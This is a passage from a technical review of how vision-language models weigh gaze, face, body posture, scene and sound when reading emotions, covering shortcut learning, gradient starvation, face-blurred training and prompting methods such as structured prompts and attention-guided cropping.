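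Zhang, Feng and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- **Names of objects:** The models could probably match names to objects, because listing the names from left to right raised accuracy by 2 points at most.
- **Instructions:** Explaining how to solve the task made almost no difference.
- **Image size:** People did well with the same 448×448-pixel images, and larger images didn't help GPT-5.2.
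- **Small eyes:** The eyes take up little of the picture, but the models also did worse than people when the much larger head was enough to find the answer.

The last check shows that the models don't read head direction very well either. They follow the head because they read the eyes even worse or because they give the eyes too little weight, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Under the ideal rule, an observer who can't make out the eyes should go by the head, so "head bias" may be a sensible way to weight the cues when the models read the eyes poorly.

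In everyday photographs, the direction of a person's head usually indicates where they are looking. GazeLLE, a specialized system for predicting where people look, and Moondream2, a small vision-language model with a function for this task, both match human performance on a benchmark of internet pictures, but they scored only 47% and 41% on the new photographs with four objects. Head direction fits the definition of a shortcut well because it works in ordinary pictures but fails when the eyes point somewhere else.

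The researchers then tested whether different training data could weaken the bias. They trained GazeLLE further on 70% of their photographs, including the pilot set, and kept 20% for testing. The results are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Test photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Head and eyes in conflict | 15.65 | 34.15 |
| Head and eyes matched | 62.82 | 70.00 |
| Natural head position | 65.22 | 76.81 |
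| Pilot set | 63.80 | 85.77 |

Accuracy on the conflicting photographs more than doubled, from below chance to 34%, which is above chance but still poor. GazeLLE kept the same design throughout, so the design can't have been the only cause of the bias. But GazeLLE doesn't produce text, and nobody ran the same experiment on a vision-language model. The test photographs also showed the same three people and the same kinds of scenes as the training photographs, so the improvement may not carry over to strangers.

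### Models can favour the head and miss the expression

A model that relies on the head may still miss the facial expression. Chen, Jia and colleagues tested this in *Reading What Images Imply* in November 2026, using 5,139 pictures of everyday scenes. They gave models a description of a person or of an expressive cue, such as a smile or a gesture, and asked for a box around it. Qwen3.5-9B (2026) placed 80.71% of the boxes for people correctly, but only 15.69% of those for expressive cues.

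Much of this difference may come from size. The typical cue fills 2% of the picture and the typical person 17.7%, and a small error in position can make a small box miss its target. A model might also use a smile without being able to draw a box around it. On a sample of 100 pictures, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash described people's attitudes about as well as the best open model, even though they correctly located fewer than 4% of the cues.

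Those descriptions can't have depended on faces alone. In a sample of 599 annotated attitudes, 76% relied on posture, gaze, action or context, with no readable facial expression. This figure is approximate because GPT-5.5 sorted the attitudes, and a person who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 79% of them. It still suggests that models of late 2026 get a fair amount of information from the rest of the picture, although it doesn't show how much of that comes from posture.

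Models may read a face very well when it fills the picture. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* reports that models' ratings of 40 emotions in portraits can agree with experts better than the experts agree with one another. This is easier than it sounds, because the four experts agreed little on most of the emotions. Still, the result fits the idea that models miss facial detail mainly when the face is small.

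### People on the wrong background

Some tests with conflicting cues suggest that models rely too much on the scene. In *Mitigating Context Bias in Vision–Language Models via Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (August 2025), Popescu, Florea and Florea cut people out of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes. They reported that the predicted emotion changed with the background in 93% of cases.

This figure comes only from BEAST, the collection of posed bodies with blurred faces. The researchers put each of the 254 bodies on five backgrounds and asked Google's Gemini (they name version 2.0 in one of their tests) for the emotion. It gave the same answer on all five backgrounds for only 18 bodies, or 7%. When they told it to ignore the background of edited pictures, this rose to 26 bodies, or 10%. (The paper's abstract gives 93% as the result with such an instruction, but it belongs to the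 plain prompt.)

The 93% figure is the share of bodies for which at least one of the five answers differed, not the share of answers that changed. If Gemini gave each body its usual label 59% of the time, all five answers would match for about 7% of bodies (0.59⁵ ≈ 0.07), leaving 93% with at least one difference. The test also had no control in which Gemini saw the same picture five times, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the background.

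The researchers also compared backgrounds that suited the emotion with backgrounds that contradicted it. Accuracy was 90% with suitable backgrounds and 55% with contradictory ones, which rose to 64% when the prompt told Gemini to focus on the person. But these scores come from a text classifier that the researchers trained on Gemini's descriptions. If happy bodies always appear against cheerful backgrounds, the classifier can get the right answer from the background alone. The 90% is therefore poor evidence that Gemini can recognize emotion from bodies, though the drop suggests that the background affected its descriptions.

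The result was much milder on EMOTIC, where faces are visible. On 300 of its photographs, Gemini named the right emotion 62% of the time from the whole picture and 51% when the analysis focused on the person. The photographs kept their original backgrounds, which usually helped, as they should. Because this test didn't put the scene and the face in conflict, it doesn't show that the scene would override a visible face.

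In the only test where visible faces contradicted the scene, Popescu and colleagues generated only 15 pictures, such as a crying child at a birthday party or an ecstatic woman at a funeral. The model described the person's emotion correctly in all of them. They conclude that models prioritize the face, then the background, then the body, and they propose a system that adds information about posture.

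The ranking is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. In the 15 generated pictures, the body probably expressed the same emotion as the face, so the two together may have outweighed the scene. The background outweighed the body only when the face was blurred. It seems that context can dominate when the face is missing, and that a very expressive person can outweigh the context.

Between these extremes, models may need help judging how much weight to give a face. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini (2024) information about both the face and the situation. When the prompt also stated how expressive the face was, the correlation between the model's ratings of positive and negative feeling and the reference ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.68. This suggests the model was not already weighting the face by how much it revealed.

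### Sound against the visible expression

Models that process video with sound can also be tested on conflicts between picture and sound, such as a sad face with a calm voice. In *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built CA-MER from 1,500 film and television clips. The emotion label matches only the picture in 500 clips, only the sound in another 500, and both in the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy. All the models also received text.

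| Model | Input | Only picture matches | Only sound matches | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA (2024) | Picture and sound | 47.7 | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| VITA-1.5 (2025) | Picture and sound | 49.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Chat-UniVi (2023) | Picture | 43.4 | 42.3 | 50.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 (2024) | Picture | 40.7 | 41.1 | 49.3 |
| SALMONN (2023) | Sound | 29.4 | 53.4 | 47.7 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on sound. The result for Emotion-LLaMA is hard to interpret because its predictions were used to help choose the correct emotion labels, although three people checked them. VITA-1.5 was not used in the labelling and shows a similar gap.

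Results from models that received no sound complicate this conclusion. These models scored about the same whether or not the picture matched the label, which suggests that they don't read visible expressions well. SALMONN, which received only sound, scored 24 points higher when the sound matched the label. So models given both probably follow the sound at least partly because they get more usable evidence from it, not only because they give it too much weight.

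The way a model represents a cue also affects which cue it follows. Emotion-LLaMA turns the video into 256 tokens and the sound into one. In its middle layers, the sound token received an attention weight above 0.15, while no visual token received more than about 0.001. Han and colleagues trained versions of the model with more and more copies of the sound token. At 256 copies, the bias reversed, and the model did better on clips where only the picture was right. The copies contained no new information, so the reversal came from the number of tokens alone.

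Nobody has tested whether this effect also applies to faces and bodies in pictures. It might, since a face is compact and a posture is spread over many visual tokens, but a face and a body pass through the same encoder, unlike pictures and sound.

A later benchmark, *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), found a similar preference. It measured how much text, sound and video each added to the models' accuracy on 4,000 Chinese and English clips. Video accounted for 33.3% of the total when all three agreed and 20.8% when they conflicted. The models favoured text, then sound, then video. This order is partly reasonable, because the text also agreed best with the overall emotion labels.

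Video input lowered the models' accuracy, but it raised accuracy once Sun and colleagues removed the visual tokens outside the person. The models could evidently use visual cues from the person, but the background had interfered.

### Face against body

In most of these experiments, the models followed the cue they could read more easily. Text and sound outweighed the visible expression, and the direction of the head outweighed that of the eyes. A strongly expressive person outweighed a contradictory scene, but the scene had a large influence once the face was blurred. A model that reads small or spread-out visual cues badly would lean in roughly this direction if it followed the ideal rule.

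No published study appears to have tested a vision-language model on pictures that combine a face showing one emotion with a body showing another. This is surprising, because such pictures have been a standard tool in research on people for years. The mismatched tennis players would be one obvious set to try.

*The influence of body posture on facial expression perception in Autism* uses a more precise design. Participants first judged faces that ranged from anger to disgust in small steps, then did the same for bodies, and finally judged the faces on an angry or a disgusted body. The researchers chose these emotions because the body strongly influences how people perceive them. They could then compare how precisely each person judged faces and bodies separately with how much the body changed that person's judgement of the face. The body influenced autistic participants more than the others.

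A model could take the same three tests. Suppose it switches from "Disgust" to "Anger" when a face without a body is 50% angry. It might switch at 40% when the face is on an angry body and at 60% when it is on a disgusted body. This 20-point difference would measure the body's influence, and the scores for faces and bodies shown separately would indicate how large the difference should be.

Researchers could then blur the face step by step. A model following the ideal rule should give the body more weight as the face blurs, until the body alone decides the answer. If a model could tell the bodies apart when shown without faces, but still ignored them as the face disappeared, it would be relying on the face too much.

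## Why training could favour faces

Training alone could make a model prefer whichever cue is easiest to read. Once a neural network gets the right answer from an easy cue, training does little to make it learn a harder one, even if the harder one is just as reliable. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly in small networks. Nobody has shown that this is why vision-language models favour faces, and most of the other explanations are guesses about training data that companies don't publish.

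### Networks that learn only the easiest cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures with a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the picture was enough to tell the two classes apart. Four standard image classifiers learned to do this perfectly but used only the digit. Their answers didn't change when the researchers swapped the vehicles at random, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers swapped the digits. One of the four networks got 95.4% right when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

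Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. By their measure, a cue is simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes using it. In one artificial dataset, a single threshold on the simple cue gave the right answer 95% of the time. The harder cues predicted the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated across seven bands, so a network had to learn six boundaries. Networks trained on the harder cues alone reached 100% accuracy, while networks that also had the simple cue ignored the others and scored about 95%.

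If a smile is like the digit and a slump is like the truck, a model could learn to read the smile but never the slump. But the digit-and-truck pictures are artificial, and the analogy depends on the face being the simpler cue. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because researchers lacked a general definition of a "feature". Posture is much harder to separate from the rest of a photograph than the digit is from the truck.

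### A classifier with a face signal and a body signal

A small example shows how the bias can arise. Suppose a classifier has to choose between "Happiness" and "Sadness". Each picture supplies a face signal of strength 3 and a body signal of strength 1, and both always point to the right answer. The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results to get a score for the right answer:

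score = 3 × w_face + 1 × w_body

Its confidence in that answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights start at zero, which gives a confidence of 50%. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then adjusts each weight after every picture:

change in weight = step size × (1 − p) × signal

The step size and (1 − p) are the same for both weights, so the face weight always grows three times as fast and the ratio of the two weights stays at 3:1. The face signal is also three times as strong, so the face contributes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much to the score as the body.

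At a score of 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the classifier's confidence is 99.3%. Hiding the face then lowers the score to 0.5 and the confidence to 62%.

More training barely helps, because the factor (1 − p) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007 and each picture now changes the weights about 75 times less than at the start. The table compares this classifier with one trained on pictures without faces, assuming very small steps.

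| Training pictures | Relative training time | Confidence with face and body | Confidence with body only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and body | 1 | 99.3% | 62% |
| Face and body | 10 | 99.9% | 68% |
| Body only | 10 | – | 99.3% |

A model can learn the body signal, but this takes ten times as long as learning the face signal. When the face is also visible, the errors that would have driven the model to learn the body signal disappear before it does so.

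### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) studied this effect more generally in *Gradient Starvation*. By their definition, one cue starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. Similarly, in the small classifier, reducing the face signal's strength from 3 to 1 would raise the body's contribution from 0.5 to 2.5 of the 5 points. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs in a simplified network with two linked cues of unequal strength.

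They also showed how much it can reduce accuracy. In one test, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits' colours matched the right answer 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. With standard training, the network got 23.7% of the test digits right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A penalty on very large scores raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The researchers used the test pictures to choose their settings, so the gain may be overstated.

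The improved network still used colour, but it had also learned the shapes. Pezeshki and colleagues compare colour to red arrows that mark every best move in a chess book. They argue that learning to follow the arrows is harmless unless it keeps a learner from learning chess. By the same reasoning, learning about faces does a vision-language model no harm if it also learns to read bodies.

A cue's frequency matters as well as its strength. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term "gradient starvation", describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. If half the pictures in the small example showed people only from the neck up, the body would supply about 5% of the score instead of 10%.

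### What the small example leaves out

Without the face, the classifier is still 62% confident in the right answer, which is enough to choose between two labels, so its accuracy would stay at 100%. Explaining why real models lost a lot of accuracy after face masking requires another factor, such as noise or a competing default. For instance, if "Neutral" were an option and had a small advantage from the start, a score of 0.5 might not be enough to beat it.

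The signals are also noiseless, which is important. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it is right) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They gave networks two noisy cues and compared each network's reliance on them with that of the best possible classifier. Linear models, which include the small classifier, were nearly unbiased. Adding one layer of nonlinear units produced a bias towards the more available cue, and the bias was larger in deeper networks. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied more on the more available cue even though it was right less often.

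This is consistent with the example, where both signals are perfect, so any positive weights give the right answers and nothing corrects the imbalance. When signals are noisy, some weights work better than others, and a linear model can find them. The example therefore shows how an imbalance can start, but not why one would survive in a large model trained on many misleading faces.

The strengths of 3 and 1 are invented too. Nobody seems to have measured how available faces and bodies are to the image encoders in these models. Size, at least, would favour the body, which is several times larger than the face in a full-length photograph. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even when the square was the better cue.

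Other properties could make up for this. A smile looks much the same on most people, while a sad posture changes with the camera angle, the clothes and whatever the person is doing. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether annotators had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive". The networks relied on smiles more than their predictive value justified. Smiles may therefore be an especially available cue, but the test compared them with another judgement about the face, not with posture.

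In the 2023 experiments with masked children, Kegkeroglou and colleagues found signs that a network could learn from the face and body together when given images of the whole child. This is hard to reconcile with the extreme version of simplicity bias, in which the harder cue contributes nothing. Gradient starvation may well be partial in real photographs, where the face is often turned away or ambiguous and the body still provides information.

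There is better evidence that large vision-language models can learn the easy cue and neglect the harder one, although it doesn't concern faces. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained InternVL2-8B (2024) to judge which of two answers about a picture was better. Although the model was trained with the pictures, it learned to judge largely from the text. Removing the pictures from the test lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points on average. When the researchers tested it on answers from other datasets, where the same textual patterns didn't hold, its average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%.

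Li and colleagues then gave more weight to training examples that a text-only model got wrong. Accuracy on the other datasets rose to 78.5%. An equivalent experiment on emotion would give more weight to photographs in which the face alone leads to the wrong answer.

### Rare emotions

Only one explanation based on emotion data, the one about rare emotions, has any experimental support in a vision-language model. In April 2026, *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* examined whether models do worse on emotions that people write about less. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL (both 2025), so they counted how often the names of 11 emotions appear in Google's digitized books. They compared these counts with the models' F1 scores on 495 video clips, 45 for each emotion.

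Gemini and Qwen tended to score higher on emotions whose names are more common words, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.80. Gemini's F1 score was 60% for happiness and 9% for helplessness, while Qwen's scores were 54% and 0%. The errors were also mostly in one direction. Models often labelled disappointed people as sad, but almost never the reverse. If the two emotions only looked alike, we would expect mistakes in both directions.

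The paper describes the word counts as a "correlative, non-causal" stand-in for the training data. Eleven emotions is also a small sample, and helplessness may be harder to see than happiness. The researchers therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL further on about 1,500 clips, with equal numbers for each emotion. The model improved on the rare emotions and spread its answers more evenly. This shows that training data can change the pattern, but not that it caused the weakness, since extra practice on rare emotions would probably help whatever the cause.

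A shortage of examples may explain why models fall back on common labels, but not why they would favour faces. The word "fear" is no rarer when it describes a body than when it describes a face. Pictures that show fear in the body may be rarer than those that show it in the face, but word counts don't measure this.

A model could still read faces better than bodies even if its training data contained as many expressive bodies as expressive faces. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

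### Explanations that are only plausible

**Framing.** People often photograph one another from the chest up. If most training pictures show a clear face and little of the body, models have fewer examples of posture to learn from, and gradient starvation would make this worse. Many photographs in HECO and EMOTIC, which Saim and colleagues used for testing, are framed this way, but that is weak evidence about the billions of pictures that models learn from.

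**Captions.** A caption is probably more likely to mention that a woman is smiling than that her shoulders are raised. A model trained on captions would then learn from many more descriptions of facial expressions than of posture. However, there appears to be no published count of the two kinds of description in a large training set.

Saim and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 (2023) write captions for HECO's photographs, then trained a text classifier to name the emotion from the captions. The classifier's F1 was 20.8%, about ten points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's from the photographs with the naive prompt. They conclude that ordinary captions leave out bodily cues, for example by saying "lost in thought" instead of mentioning slumped shoulders. But Gemini is a much stronger model than LLaVA, which may explain some of the gap. The faces were also visible in the photographs, so the captions could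 just as well have left out facial cues.

Many emotion datasets, such as AffectNet, contain only cropped faces. A model that learned the word "angry" mainly from such pictures would have little basis for connecting it with clenched fists. However, developers rarely disclose whether they use these datasets. Kegkeroglou and colleagues' network was first trained on AffectNet and still learned to use the body, so starting with face crops doesn't always prevent this.

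**Face-responsive units.** Some researchers have looked for the bias inside the image encoder. The best-known work dates from 2021, when researchers at OpenAI reported that single units in CLIP, an early encoder that learned from captions, responded to particular people and emotions. Such units show that an encoder represents faces in detail, but not that it represents bodies poorly or that a language model connected to it would ignore posture. Finding them also doesn't establish which feature of the training data produced them.

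### Training with hidden faces

The obvious test of these ideas is to hide faces during training. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Privacy Blur*, though their aim was to find out whether companies could protect people's privacy without making training pictures less useful. They trained MetaCLIP, an image encoder that learns to match pictures with captions, from scratch on 2.1 billion images, and repeated this with the faces obscured in four ways.

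The table shows how accurately each version classified ordinary, unaltered pictures, in percent. ImageNet and the two CIFAR collections contain objects and animals.

| Faces during training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 64.8 | 92.1 | 72.8 | 35.5 |
| Blurred | 64.4 | 91.0 | 70.6 | 39.0 |
| One average colour | 64.8 | 92.9 | 72.7 | 35.5 |
| Coarse pixels with noise | 64.7 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 37.3 |
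| Black square | 64.4 | 91.7 | 72.0 | 32.9 |

Hiding the faces made almost no difference to general classification. The largest changes, in both directions, were for traffic signs, which have nothing to do with faces. These changes are probably mostly chance differences between training runs.

Developers could evidently hide faces in training without ruining an encoder, which removes one practical objection to doing so. But the result doesn't show whether such an encoder would interpret body language better, because none of the four tests covers posture or emotion. An encoder can recognize a truck or a stop sign without having learned anything about people. MetaCLIP also doesn't produce text, so it is only one component of a vision-language model.

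The effect could go either way. The obscured pictures presumably kept their captions, so an encoder would still be trained to match "a smiling woman" to a picture without a visible smile. It might learn to associate the phrase with an open, upright posture, or equally with balloons and birthday cakes, and so end up relying on the scene.

Mahloujifar and colleagues came closest to testing bodies with separate networks that match the pixels of a person to points on the body. These networks scored 61.0 when trained with black squares over the faces, compared with 63.5 without the squares. Hiding faces therefore didn't improve this skill, although finding points on a body is very different from judging what a posture expresses.

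Researchers could test the idea properly by connecting the encoder trained with visible faces and the one trained with black squares over them to identical language models. They would then train both combined models in the same way and test them on the bodies in BESST. The second encoder would also suit face masking experiments better, because covered faces would not be unusual inputs for it.

Meta blurred the faces in Llama 3.2's training images, and the model's attention still concentrated on mouths. This doesn't settle whether the focus comes from seeing faces in training, because blurred images can still contain useful information. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a classifier on blurred house numbers, and it identified 84% of the digits correctly with a light blur, 72% with a heavier one, and about 20% when each digit was reduced to a single colour. If Meta's blur was similarly light,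 Llama could have learned a fair amount about expressions from blurred faces.

### Design or data

Saim and colleagues base their diagnosis of an "architectural limitation" on attention maps from only one model, Llama-3.2-11B. A preference for faces in those maps could come from how Llama connects images to text, from the images and captions it was trained on, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same architecture on different data, and different architectures on the same data.

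The paper is also inconsistent about how strong the claim is. It says in the main discussion that the attention pattern "could explain" the drop in performance, but in the summary of the same section it says the pattern "explains" the drop.

The limited evidence mostly points to training rather than model design. Further training on new photographs, with no change in design, more than doubled GazeLLE's accuracy when the head and eyes pointed in different directions. Training on balanced clips changed which emotions Qwen2.5-VL recognized, and reweighting training examples made InternVL2 less dependent on text. None of these experiments concerned faces and bodies, but in each, a bias that could have looked fixed depended on the model's training.

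Design does matter in a broader sense, because Hermann and colleagues found a larger bias in deeper networks trained on the same data. But nearly every modern model is deep and nonlinear, so this isn't evidence of a flaw specific to Llama. Saim and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, to redirect the model's attention. Fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, so if it worked, it would be evidence against their own diagnosis.

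## Attempts to make models use the body

Attempts to make models use the body also provide evidence about why they neglect it. If rewording a question is enough to make a model recognize emotions from bodies, the model already had the ability but wasn't using it. If even careful wording fails, the model may lack the ability and need better visual input or more training.

A structured prompt reduced the F1 losses from face masking by 41% to 87%, but it's not clear that it did so by making the models use posture. Researchers have systematically tested only two of the remedies on hidden faces, the structured prompt and a trained classifier called BECKI. They have tested the others with visible faces or on questions unrelated to what a person in the picture feels.

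### What the structured prompt asks for

In their structured prompt, ELENA, Saim and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert in "embodied emotions" and define these by two conditions: an emotion causes a movement or a physical response, and the movement has no purpose other than expressing the emotion. The second condition is rather strict, since running from an attacker wouldn't count as a sign of fear because its purpose is to escape.

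The model then fills in eight fields in this order:

1. **Explicit description:** the visible body parts and the emotion they express.
2. **Implicit description:** internal sensations, such as a racing heart.
3. **Narrative:** a one-line story that mentions a body part and the scene but doesn't name the emotion.
4. **Body parts:** the visible parts involved in expressing the emotion.
5. **Emotion:** one of the seven labels.
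6. **Valence:** how positive the emotion is, from 1 to 10.
7. **Arousal:** how intense it is, from 1 to 10.
8. **Dominance:** how much control or power the person has, from 1 to 10.

For the man on the bench, the model might write "slumped shoulders, lowered head" in the first field, "a heaviness in my chest" in the second, and "Sadness" in the fifth.

The order matters because a language model can use what it has already written. Here it describes the body before giving a label, whereas with the naive prompt it gives the label straight away. The three ratings come after the label, so they cannot influence it.

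Unlike the naive prompt, the structured prompt defines bodily emotion, asks for a description first and draws attention to the scene. Saim and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so we don't know which of them helps.

### Scores with the structured prompt

The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores in percent. The last column repeats the losses under the naive prompt for comparison.

| Photographs | Model | Face visible | Face masked | Loss in points | Loss with naive prompt |
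|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECO | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 34.5 | 31.5 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| HECO | Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 29.5 | 22.5 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| HECO | Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 30.1 | 23.6 | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| EMOTIC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.7 | 26.0 | 1.7 | 13.0 |
| EMOTIC | Llama-3.2-11B | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| EMOTIC | Gemma-3-12B | 28.0 | 24.8 | 3.2 | 9.3 |

On HECO, Gemini scored slightly higher with the structured prompt and no faces (31.5%) than with the naive prompt and visible faces (30.6%).

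The small losses on EMOTIC are less impressive than they look because the models scored only slightly above chance before masking. Llama's F1 fell by only 0.8 points, but its average recall fell from 21.0% to 17.5%. Guessing would give 14.3%, so masking removed about half of Llama's advantage over chance.

When faces were visible, the structured prompt made much less difference. It raised F1 by 1.5 to 3.9 points in three settings and lowered it in the other three, by 0.5 points for Gemma on HECO, 0.9 for Gemini on EMOTIC and 1.8 for Llama on EMOTIC. Saim and colleagues attribute the drops on EMOTIC to its busy scenes and multiple people. The prompt may also have drawn the models away from the face when the face was the best evidence. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

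### How much ability had the models left unused?

Under the naive prompt, the models often answered "Neutral" when they couldn't see a face. The structured prompt raised Gemini's average recall on masked HECO photographs from 19.2% to 34.7%. Making the model less cautious wouldn't by itself raise average recall above the level of guessing, so its new answers must have fitted the pictures better than random ones would.

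They may have fitted because of the scene, which the narrative field asks about. BESST's laboratory photographs avoid this problem.

| Model | F1 on BESST, naive prompt | F1 on BESST, structured prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 52.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 22.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.3 | 41.6 | 9.3 |

Llama's average recall on these pictures rose from 30.2% to 44.9%. This is the clearest evidence of an ability the model had not been using, because the bodies were the same and only the wording changed. Gemma showed a similar but smaller effect.

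Gemini's results don't fit this account. Compared with the naive prompt, the structured prompt raised its F1 by 14.6 points on masked HECO photographs and 10.4 on masked EMOTIC photographs, but hardly at all on BESST, where images show only one person and no distracting scene. A failure to use posture is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Gemini's poor scores on everyday photographs under the naive prompt.

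The naive prompt's instruction to ignore anyone whose face wasn't masked is a more likely cause, because it could make the model label the wrong person. This was not a problem on BESST, where every face is masked. Gemini may also have relied on the scene once the prompt asked for a story. Rerunning the naive prompt without the instruction would help separate these explanations.

### The body parts that models mention

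Saim and colleagues also counted the body parts in the models' answers for HECO. The table shows the share of all mentions in percent.

| Region | Face visible | Face masked |
|---|---|---|
| Head and face | 40.6 | 4.7 |
| Limbs | 17.1 | 50.2 |
| Torso | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| Internal or conceptual | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| Other | 15.1 | 14.1 |

The most common words were "eye", "mouth" and "heart" when faces were visible, and "hand", "arm" and "shoulder" when faces were masked. Saim and colleagues conclude that the prompt "successfully redirects model attention" to other parts of the body.

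The counts of body-part mentions don't show that the models used the body. The prompt for masked photographs included an instruction not to focus on the face or the masked area, which partly explains the shift. A model could also mention hands because people usually have them, or choose a label from the scene and then describe a body to match. The word "heart" made up 9.3% of the mentions for photographs with visible faces, even though the heart isn't visible in a photograph. No one measured attention weights under this prompt.

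The remaining mentions of the head and face aren't necessarily a sign of bias, although Saim and colleagues read them that way. "Head" alone accounts for 1.8 of the 4.7 points, and a lowered head is part of the man's posture.

A better test would add the same instruction to photographs with visible faces. If mentions of hands and shoulders shifted just as much, the wording of the instruction would explain most of the change. Checking whether those hands and shoulders are visible and correctly described would show how many of the mentions are based on the picture.

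### Marking people and naming cues

In a group photograph, a model may fail to identify which person the question is about. *Visual and Textual Prompts in VLLMs for Enhancing Emotion Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) addresses this with a method called SoVTP. Software draws a numbered box around each face and keeps only the larger box when two overlap. A second tool marks points on the face and identifies muscle movements, such as raised lip corners. The rest of the picture stays visible.

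The model then answers questions about the scene, the person's body language, other people's emotions and the facial muscles. Finally, it combines its answers and names the emotion.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 112 news videos with Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), adding one kind of information at a time.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Videos correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain question) | 23.2% | 26 |
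| Facial muscle movements | 30.4% | 34 |
| Scene | 33.9% | 38 |
| Body language | 41.1% | 46 |
| Other people's emotions | 45.5% | 51 |

When asked about body language, the model got eight more videos right, the same gain as from the information about facial muscles. The model describes the body itself, so this is another hint that it can get more from posture than it does when asked a plain question. But eight videos is a small gain, and six of them are among the 17 videos with more than six faces. The gain might also have been different if body language had come first.

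On DFEW, a collection of film clips, the full method raised accuracy from 31.4% to 42.3% for Qwen2-VL and from 40.8% to 46.5% for LLaVA-NeXT (2024). Wang and colleagues didn't report how much body language contributed to these results.

The method still depends heavily on faces. People reviewed the labels for the news videos, but the first draft came from DeepFace, a program that analyses faces. In the paper, "masked individual" means a highlighted person, not one with a hidden face. Wang and colleagues didn't systematically test the model with hidden faces, but they show two failures in which the target's face was blurred or blocked. They suggest sharpening or reconstructing the face, which would not make the model use the body.

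### Enlarging the part the model attends to

Posture can be hard to read when the person is small in the image. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tried to help models see small details in general by using a model's own attention to choose a region to enlarge. Their method maps how much extra attention the question draws to each patch of the image. It then slides square windows of several sizes over this map and picks one that captures a lot of attention and stands out from its surroundings. The model receives an enlarged crop of that window along with the original picture.

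LLaVA-1.5 (2023) improved from 47.8% to 55.2% on questions about text in photographs and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, a test of small details in large pictures. On three general tests with larger objects, it gained at most 1.7 points. None of the tests concerned emotion or hidden faces.

The method may not work as well on newer models. When Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) in *LookWise*, the model's score on V* stayed at 75.9%. On HR-Bench, another test with large pictures, the score fell from 67.5% to 66.4% at 4K resolution but rose from 58.9% to 64.9% at 8K.

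A more basic problem is that the method enlarges whatever the model attends to. If the model attends mostly to the face of the man on the bench, the method will enlarge his face. If the model's attention stays on the grey block after masking, as Llama's sometimes did, the method will enlarge the block. This kind of cropping helps a model that attends to the right place but can't make out the details. It can also reinforce a bias towards the wrong place.

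Shen and colleagues found a similar problem when attention drifted to a prominent adult although the question was about a child. In their method, the model first names the object it needs to find, then answers "where is the [object]?" Its attention for that question determines the crop. The method crops only when the average probability of the words in the model's first answer is low. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on V* to 86.4%, and nearly all of the gain came from naming the target.

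This method could be adapted to posture by asking where the man's shoulders are. Currently, it takes its target from the question, and "What does this person feel?" mentions only a person. A model that confidently answers "Neutral" also wouldn't look again.

A single tight crop can also remove the context that gives a detail its meaning. A hand against a cheek means little without the rest of the body. Jung, Go and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Funnel*, therefore add three crops of increasing size. The second and third are wider than the first by factors of

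1.2 + 0.6H and 1.6 + 1.2H

where H runs from 0, when all the attention is on one spot, to 1, when it is spread evenly. At H = 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 2.2. If the first crop showed the man's face, the wider ones might take in his shoulders.

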